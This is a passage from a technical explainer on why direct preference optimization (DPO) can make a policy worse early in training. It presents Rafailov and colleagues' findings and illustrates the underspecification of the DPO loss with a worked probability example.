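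The timing is harder to reconcile with ordinary overfitting. Many runs with a weak constraint did best after only a quarter of the first epoch, before the model had seen any comparison twice, so repetition can't have started the decline. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how accurately a model ranked the comparisons and how good its summaries were. In strict overfitting, ranking accuracy on new comparisons should get worse along with the summaries.

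They blame the loss function, which leaves too much undetermined. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses change relative to each other. Suppose the starting model gives three possible responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Raters compare only A and B, and each wins half the time. The starting model then has the lowest possible loss, but so does a model that gives A and B 5% each and C 90%, even though raters never compared C with anything.

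More comparisons of A and B would not constrain C's probability, but a single comparison of A and C would start to. Rafailov and colleagues saw this kind of drift in a small artificial task with one preference between two sequences of actions. During training, both sequences became less likely, and some sequences absent from the data became much more likely. This underspecification can make a policy worse even without search against a separate reward model or a loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons.
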